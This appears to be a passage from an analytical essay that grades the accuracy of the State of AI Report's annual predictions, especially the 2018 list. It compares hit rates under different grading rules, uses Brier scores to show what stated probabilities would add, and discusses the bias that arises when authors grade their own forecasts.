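Less than a year later, the prediction would clearly have been correct. On 15 May 2020, the Commerce Department announced that foreign factories would need a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used American equipment or software, as nearly all advanced factories do. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei. In August, the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei had not designed, including standard memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix.

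On 7 October 2022, the United States extended its restrictions from one company to all of China, with controls on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, three of the world's most important chipmakers, had factories there and needed special permission to keep equipping them. The US government first gave them temporary exemptions and then open-ended ones. It withdrew the open-ended exemptions in 2025 and replaced them with annual licences for 2026.

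### Wrong or early

The State of AI Report's later page about accuracy uses the chip prediction as its first example of what the misses have in common, which it describes as "Timing, more than direction". The page adds that chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022. This makes the forecast look less accurate than it was, because the May 2020 rule had already met the prediction's wording, ten and a half months after the deadline.

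The State of AI Report does not claim credit on these grounds. It argues that a one-year limit should count against early predictions, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The drug prediction shows why this is right. Someone will eventually produce the first successful drug of almost any kind if people keep trying, so without a deadline the prediction could hardly fail. The deadline was the risky part, and Benaich and Hogarth got it badly wrong. They allowed one year for something that took four and a half years on the generous reading and seven on the stricter one.

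The chip prediction was also early, but it deserves more credit. It came true in less than two years instead of one, and for the reason Benaich and Hogarth had given, China's dependence on foreign chips. Despite the wrong date, it would have prepared a reader in 2018 well for 2020.

Timing explains the other two misses much less well. The prediction about European takeovers was wrong about the size of the deals. American companies kept buying European AI start-ups, but for hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. On blocked takeovers, governments became as protective as Benaich and Hogarth expected, but mostly over chips, personal data and military technology. That forecast would have been good if it had used the longer timescale of Hogarth's essay and covered a broader range of targets.

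## What the total score means

The score for three hits, one partial and four misses depends on how much credit the partial gets. The strict hit rate divides the hits by all graded predictions and gives no credit for a partial, so it is 3/8, or 37.5%. The half-credit rate counts a partial as half a hit, so it is 3.5/8, or 43.75%, which the State of AI Report publishes as 44%. Counting the partial as a full hit would give 4/8, or 50%.

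The choice of rule also affects the score for the full record. By July 2026, the graders had recorded 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses for the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024. On its online scorecard, the State of AI Report gave a score of 66% "with partial credit", counting every partial as a hit (39/59). On its accuracy page, it gave 59% for the same predictions, counting each partial as half a hit (35/59). A reader who saw only one of these pages could not have known that the other rule changed the score by seven points. The scorecard now also uses half credit.

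Half a point is also a crude measure of a near miss. Benaich and Hogarth gave half a point to the 2019 quantum-computing prediction because it fell one start-up short of five, and to the 2018 deep-learning prediction because they did not know how to evaluate it.

### How much the disputed verdicts matter

Four of the eight verdicts for 2018 are open to serious dispute. The table compares the published verdicts with a harsh reading, a generous reading and a middle reading, which is the one closest to the evidence.

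| Prediction | Published | Harsh | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research breakthrough | Hit | Miss | Partial | Hit |
| StarCraft | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Deep learning dominates | Partial | Partial | Hit | Hit |
| Machine-learning drug | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Takeovers in Europe | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Blocked takeover | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Chips in the trade war | Miss | Miss | Partial | Partial |
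| Institution "goes dark" | Hit | Miss | Partial | Hit |
| **Strict hit rate** | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| **Half-credit rate** | 43.75% | 18.75% | 43.75% | 56.25% |

The harsh reading turns two hits into misses, because the Chinese result was a speed record that relied largely on existing methods, and neither MIRI nor OpenAI gave a geopolitical reason for withholding its work. The generous reading keeps both hits and raises two other grades. The deep learning prediction becomes a hit because Benaich and Hogarth's explanation begins with "Yes", and the chip prediction becomes a partial hit because China had warned Samsung and SK Hynix not to go along with the American ban on Huawei.

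The half-credit rate therefore ranges from about 19% to 56%, depending on who grades the predictions. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst years in the published record.

The middle reading raises two verdicts by half a point and lowers two others by the same amount, so its half-credit rate matches the published 44%. The published figure is therefore reasonable, but partly by luck. The strict rate falls from 37.5% to 25%. Leaving out the deep-learning prediction, which is fairer than grading it, lowers the middle reading to 1/7 (14%) under the strict rule and 2.5/7 (36%) with half credit.

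### The record since 2018

Benaich published the 2026 edition on 8 October, which brought the number of graded predictions to 69. The counts and half-credit rates below come from the State of AI Report, and the strict rates can be calculated from the counts.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
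| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

When partials get half credit, 2018 has the lowest score, just over one percentage point below 2025. Counting its deep learning prediction as a hit would raise 2018 to 50%, level with 2021. Under the strict rule, 2025 has by far the lowest score, because half of its predictions were partials.

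A score of three out of eight also doesn't show that Benaich and Hogarth were worse forecasters in 2018 than later. If predictions were equally hard and independent, a forecaster with a long-run success rate of 48%, the strict rate for all 69 predictions, would get three or fewer out of eight about 41% of the time. The later lists were also not all by the same people, since Hogarth stopped co-writing the report after 2022.

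The 2018 results seem to fit a pattern that the State of AI Report found in July 2026, when it sorted its record by topic. With half credit, its predictions scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Its authors concluded that they forecast technology and the people who build it better than they forecast deals and government decisions. In 2018, the five predictions about technology and its builders earned 3.5 out of five points, or 70%, while the three about deals and governments earned none.

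That large contrast depends on very few cases. "Goes dark" could belong in either group, because it concerns what a laboratory does but requires a geopolitical motive. Moving it changes the scores to 63% and 25%. Grading the chip prediction as a partial raises the second group's score again. The 2018 list also cannot independently confirm the wider pattern, since two of the four predictions behind the 38% for geopolitics come from it. The topic table leaves out one hit and one miss, so its rows add up to 57 predictions rather than 59.

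Benaich and Hogarth worded their 2018 predictions about deals and governments much more precisely than most of those about technology. Precise predictions are easier to get wrong, which may also explain the gap.

### Is a coin toss the right comparison?

The State of AI Report argues that its score of 44% should not be read as worse than guessing, because most of its predictions concern events with a low base rate, meaning that they seldom happen in any given year. Its examples include a particular acquisition collapsing and an amount crossing a particular dollar threshold. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing".

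Under the published 2018 verdicts, a person who answered "no" to all eight predictions would have been right about the four misses and half right about the partial, scoring 4.5/8, or 56%. That is one point more than Benaich and Hogarth scored, but a list of eight "no" answers would have been useless to readers.

A low base rate is a good excuse for the misses, but it doesn't make the vague hits more impressive. The drug prediction, the two takeover predictions and the chip prediction named fairly specific events that were unlikely within a year, and all four missed. The deep-learning prediction was that nothing unusual would happen. Among the hits, the Chinese breakthrough was almost certain on a loose reading, and "goes dark" counted as a hit only if its boldest condition was dropped. StarCraft was the only specific prediction that clearly came true.

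Outside forecasts give some indication of how hard one of the later lists was. In November 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines users' numerical forecasts, posed the question *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). The 31 forecasters' median was 4.01, with quartiles of 3.02 and 4.95. The authors, whose grading settled the question, judged five true.

The forecasters expected about four of the eight graded predictions to succeed, and the authors counted five. A coin toss was therefore a fairly reasonable comparison for this list, although some predictions may have been near-certain and others long shots. The forecasters were asked about the authors' verdicts rather than the events themselves, so they may have allowed for generous grading, and a total of five does not show that five predictions came true.

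### What probabilities would add

Benaich and Hogarth did not say how confident they were in any of the 2018 predictions. They may have thought a StarCraft breakthrough 90% likely and a successful drug only 20% likely, but the slide presents both without probabilities. Forecasters are well calibrated, in the usual sense, if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check that without the percentages, although the State of AI Report says that its scorecard lets its authors "check our own calibration over time".

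The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts that do have probabilities. For each prediction, the grader takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of predictions, p is the probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

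This example uses the three 2018 predictions with the clearest outcomes. The StarCraft prediction came true, and the ones about the drug and the European takeovers did not. The probabilities are invented.

| Prediction | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Confident forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Drug | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
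| European takeovers | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.03** | | **0.54** |

If both people had published the three predictions without probabilities, each would have a strict hit rate of one in three. The Brier score distinguishes the cautious forecaster, who knew which events were unlikely, from the confident one, who scored much worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

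Adding probabilities would not fix vague wording, because somebody still has to decide whether each prediction came true. The blogger Scott Alexander makes yearly predictions with probabilities attached, and in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* he throws out those that turned out to be confusing or that depended on something that never happened. It would have been sensible to throw out the deep-learning prediction too.

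The State of AI Report now invites visitors to vote on its open predictions. Those votes could measure how likely each event seemed beforehand, though not how confident the authors were.

### Grading one's own predictions

Benaich and Hogarth gave themselves more misses than hits on their first set of predictions. The State of AI Report's grading rules are valuable because the original wording and the reasons for each verdict are public, so anyone can challenge a verdict, such as the one on the "goes dark" prediction.

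The graders have sometimes been strict, too. One 2025 prediction was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the backlash became a major campaign issue, but the graders gave the prediction only a partial because the elections were still a month away. The State of AI Report has also published essays on why it was wrong about Apple and about investment in humanoid robots.

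The same people write, restate and grade the predictions, which weakens the total score. In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth dropped conditions when they restated the 2018 list. A later restatement is more serious because it added a second way for the prediction to come true. Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues (2023) predicted in *State of AI Report 2023* that a large AI company would acquire a chip company focused on inference, which means running a model after its training. A year later, Benaich restated this as "acquires or builds" and graded it "YES". The evidence was that Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly raising money for such a project and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build" their own chips. If those four companies were continuing earlier work, the broader version was already true before the year began. The scorecard now includes an acknowledgement that the wording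 was broader, but it still lists the prediction as a hit.

This also affected traders on Manifold, a website for betting play money on future events. At one point they gave the original prediction a 31% chance in the market *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*. The market's rules tied its result to the 2024 verdict, so a trader who correctly doubted that any purchase would happen stood to lose.

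Another 2023 prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of America's Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. Benaich graded this a hit too, citing a song from before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The ActivityNet result in the 2018 verdicts also came from before the prediction it was used to grade. If these two 2023 hits were regraded as misses, that year's half-credit rate would drop from 60% to 40%, below the published score for 2018. The first edition may therefore be at the bottom of the table partly because later editions were graded more leniently.

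In *State of AI Report 2023*, the website's page about the same edition, Benaich (2023) warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success", which is what both of those verdicts do.

The graders also have an interest in a good record, because a reputation for foresight helps an investor. When Benaich introduced the latest edition in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), he mentioned three past predictions, all successes. Journalists may also repeat the verdicts. Fortune (2024) reported that Benaich "grades himself" and then listed some things he "got right", including the Hollywood prediction.

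Still, the 2018 verdicts do not look like a systematic attempt to inflate the score. Benaich and Hogarth graded themselves too generously on China and secrecy, but too harshly on deep learning and chips. Independent graders would help most with borderline cases like these. Two outsiders could each grade the original sentences without seeing Benaich and Hogarth's verdicts, and the State of AI Report could publish all three sets of grades. Grading about ten predictions a year would not take the outsiders long.
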